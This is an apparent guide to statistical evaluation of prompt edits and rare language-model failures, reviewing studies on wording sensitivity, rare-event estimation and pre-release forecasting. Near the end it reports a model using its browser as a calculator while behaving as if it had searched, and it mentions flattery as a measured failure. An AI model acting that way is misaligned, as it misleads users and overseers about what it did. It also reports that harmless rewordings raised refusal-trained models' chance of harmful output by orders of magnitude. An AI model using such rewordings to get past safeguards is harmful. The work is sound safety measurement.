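Acharyya and colleagues change the null hypothesis. Instead of assuming that the new prompt has the same output distribution as the old one, they assume that it behaves like some prompt in a set that the user considers equivalent to the old one. For yes-or-no outputs, the test works like this:

1. Choose $m$ prompts at random from the equivalent set.
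2. Draw $r$ outputs from each and calculate the share of "Yes", $\hat p_j$.
3. Do the same for the new prompt to get $\hat p'$.
4. Find the smallest gap, $T = \min_j |\hat p_j - \hat p'|$.
5. Conclude that the new prompt differs if $T$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$.

The set has to be large enough to cover the range of harmless variation. Suppose the true rates of equivalent prompts spread evenly between 85% and 95%, and the threshold is 1 point. A harmless new prompt with a rate of 95%, at the edge of the range, has a 10% chance of being within 1 point of any one randomly chosen prompt. The chance that it is further away from all $m$ of them, which would cause a false alarm, is $0.9^m$. This falls below 10% at 22 prompts. If the range runs from $a$ to $b$ and $\alpha$ is the acceptable risk of a false alarm, the requirement is

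$$m \geq \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{b-a}\right)}.$$

This calculation treats the rates as known, but in practice they are estimates. Each extra prompt adds a chance that its estimated rate will be close to the new prompt's by luck and hide a real change. The test therefore needs many outputs per prompt as well as many prompts.

In the Fisher experiment, the equivalent set varied his title, the form of his name, the verb ("was a" or "worked as a"), and his profession ("statistician" or "biostatistician"). The new test raised far fewer unwanted alarms about the dots. It still detected a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist", but had less power to detect a change to "geneticist", which is closer in meaning to the original.

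Acharyya and colleagues needed at least two million outputs to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 10%, partly because their worst-case bounds are loose. The whole experiment used about 24 million outputs, which took about 100 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost about $200. Those outputs were one-word answers from a small model. The shop would have to sample and judge replies of 100 words each, which would cost more.

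The result also depends on which wordings the user puts in the set. Someone could reasonably object that a biostatistician is not just any statistician. Because the test uses only the smallest gap, one odd wording in the set can keep the test from flagging any new prompt with a similar rate.

### Comparing an edit with paraphrases of the same size

Yang and colleagues compare how far an edit moves a model's outputs with how far a paraphrase moves them. They took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, leaving out those where the patient's gender matters to the diagnosis. An 8-billion-parameter model changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question, a difference that was not significant. Without the paraphrase baseline, the 14.9% would have looked like strong evidence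 of gender bias.

A 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. The difference was small but statistically significant, so the model probably responded to gender, though much less than the 7.4% suggests.

No one can change the patient's gender in a text without changing its words. Researchers in causal inference call such an edit a compound treatment, because it combines the change of interest with other changes. Adding "Be brief." to a prompt is also a compound treatment. It asks for a shorter reply, but it also makes the prompt two words longer and ends it with a blunt command.

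A fair baseline has to change about as much text as the edit does. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of tokens changed by a paraphrase from 5% to 60%, a small Llama model changed its decision about care at home for 14% of patients, up from 6%. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) also found that changing more tokens was more likely to cause prompt sensitivity. Comparing a one-word edit with a complete rewrite could therefore hide a real effect, and if a long edit is compared with a light paraphrase, the effect of rewording could be mistaken for the intended one.

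The researchers measured the percentage of tokens that each edit changed and asked GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changed the same percentage, allowing up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point. One gender swap changed one of 58 tokens, and the matching paraphrase turned a "somewhat intense" ache into a "fairly intense" one. They found a match for 98% of the gender edits, but for only 22% of the edits that changed more than a fifth of the text. When they failed, the paraphrase always changed too little, which made the baseline easier to exceed.

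They then applied these baselines to MedPerturb, the set of 100 patient descriptions on which two Llama models had answered triage questions. They tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model with five measures each, for a total of 120 tests. The edit moved the answers significantly more than its paraphrase did in only 5 tests. These five results came from just two combinations, both involving colourful language and the smaller model.

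The same study's permutation test, which compared each edit with sampling noise alone, found a significant shift in 14 of the 24 combinations. Only 2 of those 14 exceeded the paraphrase baseline. The baseline may not be the only reason for the drop because, as Yang and colleagues point out, the two analyses used different statistics, and showing that an edit has a larger effect than a paraphrase is harder than showing that it has any effect. Still, a team that checked only for sampling noise would have reported 12 effects that it could not distinguish from those of rewording.

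### Size and direction

The simplest measure of an edit's effect is the *flip rate*, the share of inputs for which the model's answer changes. It doesn't count shifts in probability that leave the most likely answer the same, such as a drop in the probability of "Yes" from 95% to 85%.

Yang and colleagues recommend calculating the divergence separately for each input. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between 95% and 85% is 0.021, which is small but above zero. For each patient, they subtracted the paraphrase's divergence from the edit's, then tested whether the average difference was positive. In simulations, this test detected many effects that the flip rate missed. It helped most when nearly all the answers were the same, as on one question where the smaller model said yes for 99 of the 100 patients.

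Divergence has no direction, so the researchers used regression when they expected the outputs to move a particular way. They gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Then they swapped the person's gender and fitted

$$\Delta_i = \beta d_i + \text{error},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change in the log-odds of "professor" for biography $i$, and $d_i$ is +1 if the swap made the person female and −1 if it made the person male. The estimate of $\beta$ was about −0.5. For a biography with even odds, a swap to female would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to about 38%. Few biographies were that close to even, so for the larger model the swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. The method can therefore find a real effect, even one that rarely changes the final answer.

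Direction also matters when a result is not significant. Suppose paraphrases move the share of "Yes" answers by 10 points, up or down at random, while an edit always lowers it by 5 points. A test that compares only the size of the shifts would miss the edit's effect, because it is smaller than a paraphrase's. The effect is still real, since the edit consistently lowers the share while the paraphrases' shifts cancel out on average.

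This leaves some doubt about one of the paper's negative results. On DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, changing a person's race from white to Black raised the log-odds of "Yes" by an average of 1.00 in the larger Llama model, yet none of the 14 demographic changes tested moved the answers significantly more than paraphrases did. These tests did not account for the direction of the changes, so the models may still have favoured some groups slightly but consistently.

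Yang and colleagues acknowledge three other limits. Their paraphrases may change the meaning, especially in medical texts, which would inflate the baseline and hide real effects. Their medical samples are small. The per-input measures need next-token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide and which reveal little about a 100-word reply.

Some effects clearly exceed a rewording baseline. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the patient's gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. *ACE-Align* (2026) had a model answer survey questions as people with or without a college education. As placebos, the paper changed "Respondent A" to "Respondent B" or altered the initial of the person's name. Changing the education level shifted the answers significantly more than either placebo did.

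### How sensitive models are to wording

If current models barely respond to rewording, a baseline is an unnecessary expense. Researchers disagree about how large prompt sensitivity is.

Early studies found that language models were alarmingly sensitive to the formatting and wording of prompts, though the models they tested are now old. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a method, developed by Sclar and colleagues in 2023, that varied only formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and measured how much a model's performance changed. Mizrahi and colleagues found that paraphrasing the instructions could change the ranking of 20 models. Cao and colleagues found a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat.

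*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the measured sensitivity to rewording came from the scoring. On multiple-choice tests, researchers often compared the probabilities a model gave to the listed options instead of letting it write an answer. On other tests, a program looked for an answer in a fixed format, so it could mark a correct answer wrong because it was formatted differently.

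One study tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2, a small open model, had accuracies from 25% to 90% across templates under the old scoring method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged whether the written answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. A program that recognised equivalent mathematical expressions also gave stable scores, so the improvement did not depend on using a model as the judge.

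But accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. If, out of 100 answers, a new template changes seven from right to wrong and seven from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though 14 answers changed. When people checked the outputs in the same study, only 73% of questions were answered correctly under all 12 templates or incorrectly under all 12. Some of the differences between templates may be near-ties, since Hua and colleagues used greedy decoding, which can turn a tiny shift in probabilities into a different answer.

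Newer results are mixed. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) edited questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing their meaning. For each type of edit, they recorded the largest drop in accuracy and averaged it across the benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level edits | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 0.4 points |
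| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 points | 5.7 points |
| Six open-weight models | 7.1 to 9.4 points | 0 to 1.2 points |

Paraphrasing therefore had little effect on any model except GPT-5. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because each comes from the worst of several edits and Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once. They acknowledge that they could not separate the edits' effect from sampling noise.

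In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence that prompt sensitivity remains. Their study is also the closest to the shop's case, because it concerns instructions about length. They asked for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words and counted the words with a program, so the results did not depend on a judge's opinion. The table shows how often the answers had the right length for four versions of the instruction, where N is the number of words requested.

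| Instruction | Average of 11 models | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.2% | 80.7% | 63.7% |
| "Your answer should have no length other than N words." | 36.9% | 67.0% | 62.3% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 27.9% | 78.3% | 42.7% |
| "Use no word count except N." | 18.7% | 24.0% | 32.3% |

The first instruction scored 49.5% in a separate run, so sampling noise can't explain these differences. Ambiguity can't explain all of them either. Five people all agreed that the first two instructions in the table required exactly N words, yet compliance with the second was 12 points lower.

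Compliance also varied across wordings more natural than "Use no word count except N". Claude Opus 4.8 had the right length in only 35.7% of its answers to "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N." Wording mattered less when Zhan and colleagues allowed any length from 8 to 12 words. Asking models to avoid other lengths then lowered compliance by about 9 points on six models, compared with about 21 points for exact counts on the larger group of 11. "Be brief." is looser still, so it may be less sensitive to wording.

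In other tasks, rewording has no clear effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested what four models would deal with first in situations such as rain falling on a watercolour and on a dog in a waterproof coat. The researchers reworded 262 of these prompts, drew four outputs from each new version, and found no reliable average shift in the models' priorities.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Hua and colleagues mostly varied the instructions around a question and measured average accuracy. Zhan and colleagues varied the instruction the model had to follow, and Yang and colleagues counted changes in individual answers. Rigid scoring exaggerated the early results, but wording still matters for some tasks and models. The clearest remaining disagreement is about paraphrased questions, where GPT-5's drop of 5.7 points doesn't fit the general finding that accuracy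 is stable. Repeated runs could show how much of that drop is noise. Since sensitivity varies so much, the shop has to measure its own baseline rather than use one from someone else's task.

### The judge's prompt also has a wording

A model judge can remove the errors caused by rigid scoring but add errors of its own. *JudgeSense* (2026) raises this objection to Hua and colleagues' argument, noting that the judge may be sensitive to its own prompt.

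Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how consistent judges' verdicts were across five wordings of each judge's prompt. When they repeated the same wording five times at near-zero temperature, the verdicts agreed with a kappa of 0.89. Across different wordings, kappa averaged 0.40 in their main table, though their text gives 0.24. People rating answers under the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. The judges were more consistent when they checked whether an answer followed from given evidence (0.69) than when they rated the general quality of a dialogue (0.26), which is closer to deciding whether a customer would find a reply acceptable.

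The shop should therefore choose the judge's prompt before the comparison and use it for every version of the complaint prompt. If the judge is slightly too strict with all of them, much of the error will cancel when the shop subtracts one rate from another. The shop can also repeat the judging with a second wording of the judge's prompt and check whether the difference between the complaint prompts remains. Subasic and colleagues also found that verdicts were much more stable when combined across several wordings.

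### Testing the request for brevity

To find out whether the request for brevity improves its replies, the shop needs several prompts that make the request and several that don't.

1. Write six versions of the complaint prompt that mean the same, starting with the original.
2. Make a copy of each and add a request for brevity. Use a different wording each time, such as "Be brief.", "Keep it short." or "Use as few words as you can."
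3. Ask someone who hasn't seen any results to reject versions that change the meaning. "Reply in one sentence", for example, asks for more than brevity.
4. Draw 200 replies from each of the 12 prompts under the same settings, for the same complaint.
5. Judge all 2,400 replies without showing the judge which prompt they came from.

The shop should draw many replies from each prompt, because with only one reply per version it would mistake some sampling noise for an effect of wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that 10% to 34% of the variance in outputs arose within the same model. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures sampling noise and the effect of wording separately, using 10 random seeds for one wording and then 30 wordings at temperature 0. The shop should use its normal temperature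 throughout, because greedy decoding can hide or exaggerate a shift.

The table shows two sets of invented results, as percentages of acceptable replies. In both, the original prompt improves from 70% to 80%.

| Version | Case A: without request | Case A: with request | Case B: without request | Case B: with request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 70 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| 2 | 66 | 83 | 82 | 71 |
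| 3 | 73 | 79 | 61 | 74 |
| 4 | 75 | 81 | 77 | 72 |
| 5 | 68 | 74 | 66 | 63 |
| 6 | 68 | 83 | 76 | 84 |
| Average | 70 | 80 | 72 | 74 |
| Standard deviation | 3.4 | 3.3 | 7.8 | 7.3 |

If the shop had tested only its original prompt, it would have seen the same significant improvement in both cases.

In case A, the gain is larger than the variation from rewording. The groups differ by 10 points, about three times the standard deviation within each group. With 200 replies per prompt, sampling noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, so the wordings within each group hardly differ in their results. All six pairs improve, by an average of 10 points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 15. This interval is based on the six differences because the 200 replies to one prompt all share its wording and are not independent evidence about brevity in general. A permutation test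 that swaps the labels within whole pairs has 64 arrangements, and only two are as extreme as the real one, so the p-value is 0.03.

In case B, three pairs improve and three get worse. The average gain is only 2 points, with an interval from about −8 to +12, and the same permutation test gives a p-value of 0.66. The spread within each group is more than twice what sampling noise would produce, so the wording affects the replies. Adding "Be brief." may really have improved the shop's original prompt, but other requests for brevity didn't reliably help.

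If the shop only wants to choose between two exact prompts, it can use the better one without knowing why it is better. The rewording baseline matters if the shop wants to add requests for brevity to its other prompts, or expects the benefit to last after someone next edits this one. In case B, version 6 with the request scored 84%, but the best of 12 scores is probably partly luck, so the shop should test that prompt on fresh replies before choosing it.

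If wording has a large effect, testing more versions of the prompt makes the estimate more precise than sampling more replies to each version. In case B, the standard error of the average gain is 3.9 points. Doubling the number of replies per prompt would lower it only to about 3.7. Using 12 pairs with 100 replies from each prompt would lower it to about 3.1 without increasing the total number of replies.

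The shop could also add short neutral sentences, such as "Reply below.", to its original prompt as placebos and record how much each one changes the share of acceptable replies. If "Be brief." raises the share more than each of 19 placebos does, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. The same test works with a general measure such as the energy distance, which needs only the replies and not the model's token probabilities. The shop should also record the length of the replies. If the requests for brevity don't shorten replies more than the placebos do, the model is probably not following them, and any gain in acceptability must have another cause.

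## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a small sample

Suppose the shop draws 300 replies to its complaint prompt and none of them promises a refund the shop doesn't owe. The prompt could still produce such promises. If it did so once in 500 replies on average, more than half of all samples of 300 would contain none.

### What a clean sample rules out

If the true failure rate is $\theta$, a single reply is clean with probability $1-\theta$, and $n$ independent replies are all clean with probability $(1-\theta)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

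$$(1-\theta)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-\theta)$ is about $-\theta$ when $\theta$ is small. For 300 replies the limit is 0.99%, so the failure rate could still be as high as about 1% even if none of them fail. Ruling out rates above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 replies without a failure, and ruling out rates above one in a million takes about 3 million.

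Medical researchers call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators require it when a drug trial has found no cases of a particular side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a version that lets researchers choose the confidence level. At 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces the 3, and the limit for 300 replies rises to 1.5%.

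A clean sample is only as reliable as the method used to detect failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a count of zero to ask how thorough the detection was. If the shop's judge misses half of all refund promises, a clean sample of 300 is still consistent with a true rate of up to 2%. This limit also applies only to the complaints the shop used.

### Telling two small rates apart

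Suppose the old prompt produced three refund promises in 300 replies and the new one produced none in another 300. This is only weak evidence that the new prompt is safer. If the two rates are equal, each of the three failures was equally likely to appear in either sample, and all three would appear in the same one about a quarter of the time. The split would have to be six to none before the p-value fell below 0.05.

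Confirming that an edit has halved a failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes far more replies. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the number needed from each prompt is

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.005 \times 0.995}{0.005^2} \approx 4{,}700.$$

Confirming that a failure rate has halved takes enough replies to expect about 47 failures from the old prompt and 23 or 24 from the new one. Those counts are about the same however rare the failure is, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 requires about 470,000 replies per prompt.

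Whether such a small rate matters depends on how many replies go out. A shop that sends 50 a day sends about 18,000 a year, so a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means about two bad replies a year. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that at a million queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million produces an average of one failure a day. (Their footnote treats this average as the chance of at least one failure on a given day, but that chance is about 63%.) ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, a figure cited by Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. At that volume, the same rate would mean more than 2,500 failures a day.

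### Kinds of failure that nobody has listed

The rule of three works only for a failure the shop has already identified. The shop may worry more about failures it hasn't thought of. A method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers can estimate how common those are.

Suppose the shop sorts 200 replies into kinds. It finds 160 acceptable replies, 22 curt ones, 12 with a wrong delivery date, and six that each fail in a way no other reply does. One of these invents a phone number, for example, and another is in French. The *Good–Turing estimate* is the number of kinds that appear exactly once, $n_1$, divided by the sample size:

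$$\frac{n_1}{n} = \frac{6}{200} = 3\%.$$

About 3% of future replies will therefore be of kinds that the shop hasn't seen yet. To see why, imagine setting aside one of the 200 replies and asking whether its kind appears among the other 199. If not, that reply would have been a surprise. This is true only of the six one-offs, so six replies in 200 would have been surprises. In symbols, if kind $k$ has probability $\theta_k$, the expected value of $n_1/n$ is

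$$\sum_k \theta_k (1-\theta_k)^{n-1},$$

which is exactly the probability that the last of $n$ outputs belongs to a kind absent from the rest.

The estimate is rough, since another 200 replies could easily contain three one-offs or ten. It also depends on how finely the shop sorts failures. If the shop treated each of the 12 wrong dates as a separate kind of failure, there would be 18 one-offs and the estimate would rise to 9%. The 3% also doesn't measure how serious the unseen failures are.

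The shop can use the same count to compare prompts if the samples are the same size and the same person sorts both. If the old prompt's 200 replies had contained a single one-off, compared with six for the new prompt, the new prompt would look less predictable, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight.

### Ten thousand draws for each request

Angell and colleagues measured how much can be missed by looking at a single output. They gave 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark to five open-weight models trained to refuse such requests. From each model, they generated one output per request by greedy decoding and 10,000 at temperature 1, nearly 16 million outputs in all. They used a language model to judge which outputs were harmful.

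| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy output | Requests with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% in the right-hand column mostly shows that many requests have a small but real chance of drawing a harmful output. It is not a failure rate, because a request that draws a harmful output once in 10,000 attempts still has a 63% chance of being counted. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe under greedy decoding, but were ten points apart in the larger samples.

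A count of "at least one" is also very sensitive to the judge's false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000 would by itself put 63% of requests in that column. Olmo-3-7B scored only 17.9% in the table, so if the judge's false-alarm rate was the same for every model, it can't have been much above 1 in 50,000. In that case, most of Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0% is probably real, but the rate may have differed between models.

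### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 outputs for every request takes a lot of compute, and it still isn't enough to estimate the rate of failures much rarer than 1 in 10,000. With *importance sampling*, the researchers instead draw outputs from a version of the model they have altered to fail more often, then correct the estimated failure rate for the difference between the two models.

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability of output $y$ under the original model, $q(y \mid x)$ its probability under the substitute, and $h(y)$ equal 1 if $y$ is a failure and 0 if it isn't. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ leaves the failure rate unchanged:

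$$\theta = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,h(y) = \sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,h(y).$$

The last expression is an average over the substitute's outputs, so the researchers can estimate it by drawing $n$ outputs from the substitute and computing

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i).$$

The ratio is the output's *weight*. Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 outputs and the substitute fails 10% of the time. In the simplest case, each failing output is 1,000 times as likely under the substitute, so each has a weight of 0.001. In 500 draws the substitute produces about 50 failures, and the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. The original model would average 0.05 failures in 500 draws, so 95% of such samples would contain none.

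In this ideal case the estimate is typically off by about 13%. Getting the same precision from the original model would take about 556,000 draws, more than 1,000 times as many. Angell and colleagues report a saving of 10 to 20 times, because 500 to 1,000 weighted draws came close to the estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. A comparison with only 10,000 ordinary draws could hardly have shown a larger saving. Those ordinary estimates were also least reliable for the rarest failures, where the method matters most. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears about once in 10,000 draws, and the comparison left out requests for which the ordinary draws contained no failures.

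The same approach worked for two milder problems, flattering the user and inventing facts. On 20 leading but harmless questions for each problem, importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. It helped more with flattery, which was rarer.

### When the weights mislead

In the ideal example, the substitute makes every failure more common by the same factor. Suppose instead that the model can promise a refund in two ways, with probabilities of 6 and 4 in 100,000. The substitute produces the first 10% of the time but the second only once in 10,000 draws. The first has a weight of 0.0006 and the second a weight of 0.4.

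About 95% of samples of 500 contain only the first kind and give estimates of around 6 in 100,000, which is 40% too low. Most of the others contain one instance of the second kind, which adds 0.4/500 and raises the estimate to about 86 in 100,000. The average estimate over many samples is correct, but hardly any single estimate is close to it. The estimates from the 95% of samples that miss the second kind also look stable.

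Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. It gets worse as outputs get longer, because an output's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the original model gives each token in a 100-token reply a probability only 5% higher than the substitute does, the weight is about 131. Their method for building a substitute is designed to make all forms of a failure more common while keeping the weights similar. On events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. However, the models were small, and the test events were simple ones that a program could check, such as whether certain tokens appear. Even then, with 128 outputs per estimate, users who wanted a 95% guarantee on a typical event that rare would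 have had to allow for the estimate being about 16 times too high or too low.

A judge's false alarms are especially damaging here. In the example with 500 draws, an ordinary harmless reply has a weight of about 1.1. Wrongly flagging one such reply adds 1.1/500, or 0.22 percentage points, to an estimate that should be 0.01%, so someone needs to read the flagged outputs with large weights before trusting the result.

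Liu and colleagues tested Angell and colleagues' method against one of their own that needs no substitute. Their method pauses the original model at several points, groups the partial outputs by how likely they seem to end in failure, and copies the ones that seem most likely to fail. Suppose the shop has 100 half-written replies, each representing 1% of the distribution, and two of them have started to discuss refunds. The method keeps 50 copies of those two and 50 of the rest. The refund copies together still represent 2% of the distribution, or 0.04% each. If five of them promise a refund that isn't owed, and none of the other replies do, the estimated failure rate is 0.2%.

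On three categories of harmful request to a Llama model, with about 1,000 draws each, the average estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was off by 31%, 44% and 129%, while the rival method's was off by 14%, 16% and 26%. Researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than a competitor's, so the size of this gap deserves some caution.

In a harder test, a very small model wrote toxic stories with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, and each method had 14,336 draws. Across 40 repetitions, estimates from the rival method's best version had a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000, which is larger than the probability being estimated. Ordinary sampling would have had about 2.9 in 100,000, so the rival was only about twice as efficient. Angell and colleagues' method had 3.7 in 100,000, which is worse than ordinary sampling. Importance sampling can therefore greatly reduce the number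 of draws needed or not reduce it at all, and its gain on one task is a poor predictor of its gain on another.

The comparison also matters to anyone whose criteria change while they read outputs. Liu and colleagues widened the definition of failure and reused the old draws. Angell and colleagues' method then underestimated the new rates by 20% to 58%, because its substitute had concentrated on the old kind of failure. Most of the other method's estimates were within a few percent of the new rates.

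### Rewordings and models without public weights

Because their estimates took less computation, Angell and colleagues could check how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more effective. Many of the rewordings changed the probability of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. This example is extreme because it compares the original request with the highest of 25 estimates, and a figure as low as 1 in 8 million is hard to check. But ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful outputs much sooner. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when the next customer words the request differently.

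Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so users of most commercial models can't apply it. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only send prompts and read outputs. They break one rare event into a chain of more common ones. If 10% of prompts lead to an output of more than 500 tokens, 10% of those lead to more than 1,000, and 10% of those lead to more than 2,000, then one prompt in 1,000 leads to more than 2,000. At each step they use a program to search for new prompts near those that have already reached the current level.

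Eshra and colleagues applied this method to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other models, using as few as 200 outputs. The method works better for failures that vary in degree, such as excessive length, than for those that are either present or absent, such as making a promise. A program assembled the prompts from random tokens, and the researchers warn that the resulting probabilities don't describe real use.

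These methods are all recent. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) presents another and calls the field "still in its infancy". When Yang, Mittal and colleagues tried the paper's method on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, it found none.

### Forecasting the worst input

So far the input has been fixed, but a deployed model receives far more inputs than anyone can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to predict how likely the worst of those inputs are to produce a failure. The method gives each test query a failure rate, the probability that an output to it shows the failure. A query can have a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 even if nobody has seen it fail, so these rates contain information that a list of passes doesn't.

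They convert each failure rate $\theta$ into a score, $s = -\ln(-\ln\theta)$, which rises as $\theta$ rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that among the highest scores the share $S(s)$ of queries scoring above $s$ often follows

$$\ln S(s) \approx as + b.$$

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds is then $-(\ln n + b)/a$.

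Suppose that one in 100 of the shop's complaints has a failure rate of at least $10^{-4}$, and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least $10^{-3}$. The exponent's magnitude falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the method assumes that it falls by a quarter again with every further factor of ten. The shop can then estimate, without receiving 100,000 complaints, that one in 10,000 has a failure rate of at least $10^{-2.25}$, or 0.6%, and one in 100,000 has a rate of at least $10^{-1.69}$, or 2%.

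Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on older Claude models, using queries that sought dangerous chemical and biological information. Across all settings, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some of the misses must have been very large.

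Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than the probability of any harmful output. A smaller test used repeated sampling and a keyword check, and its forecasts were also accurate. Angell and colleagues later replaced the single-sentence probability with their own estimates and found that they could use 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70% well. The test was easy because they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups.

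The forecasts can also show danger where no single query looks dangerous. If $n$ queries have failure rates $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-\theta_i).$$

With 100,000 queries that each fail once in 100,000 attempts, this is 63%.

All of this assumes that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and that the test set is large enough to include the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. If one complaint in 5,000 comes from a lawyer, a test set of 500 has a 90% chance of containing none, in which case the line describes only how the model answers everyone else.

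### How forecasts have done against real use

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested Jones and colleagues' method on prompts labeled toxic in a dataset of real user messages to a chatbot. They counted an output as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

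Chance alone doesn't explain this, because the random error in the fitted line usually makes the forecast too high. Schwarzer and Niekum show mathematically that a forecast can come out too low if the highest scores curve upward from the line or if the test set lacks a rare, risky kind of input. They propose that developers change the model so that its worst cases fall closer to the line, which someone who only writes prompts can't do. On the toxic prompts, this change cut the squared error to about a third.

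OpenAI has tested a simpler forecast that counts failures directly instead of extrapolating. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Their forecast was the share of these replies that were failures. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and compared the forecasts with what happened after release. For GPT-5.4, the latest model, they fixed the forecasts after its release but before looking at the outcomes.

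Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. The correlation somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because some failures are always more common than others. Assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model would have worked about as well. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than that assumption on 11 of 20 kinds of failure and no better overall. It was more useful for the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer on eight.

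The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was a 21-fold underestimate of how often the model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases in 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, and estimate that the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences. One model graded both the simulated and the real replies, so the comparison would not reveal any mistakes it made on both.

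They also set a threshold for failures that nobody had listed. A new kind of failure with a rate of about 0.003% would appear about 20 times in their sample of 700,000 replies, and almost certainly at least ten times. They assumed that their audit would detect anything that appeared that often, and it found nothing new in GPT-5.4. Simulations can still miss rarer failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

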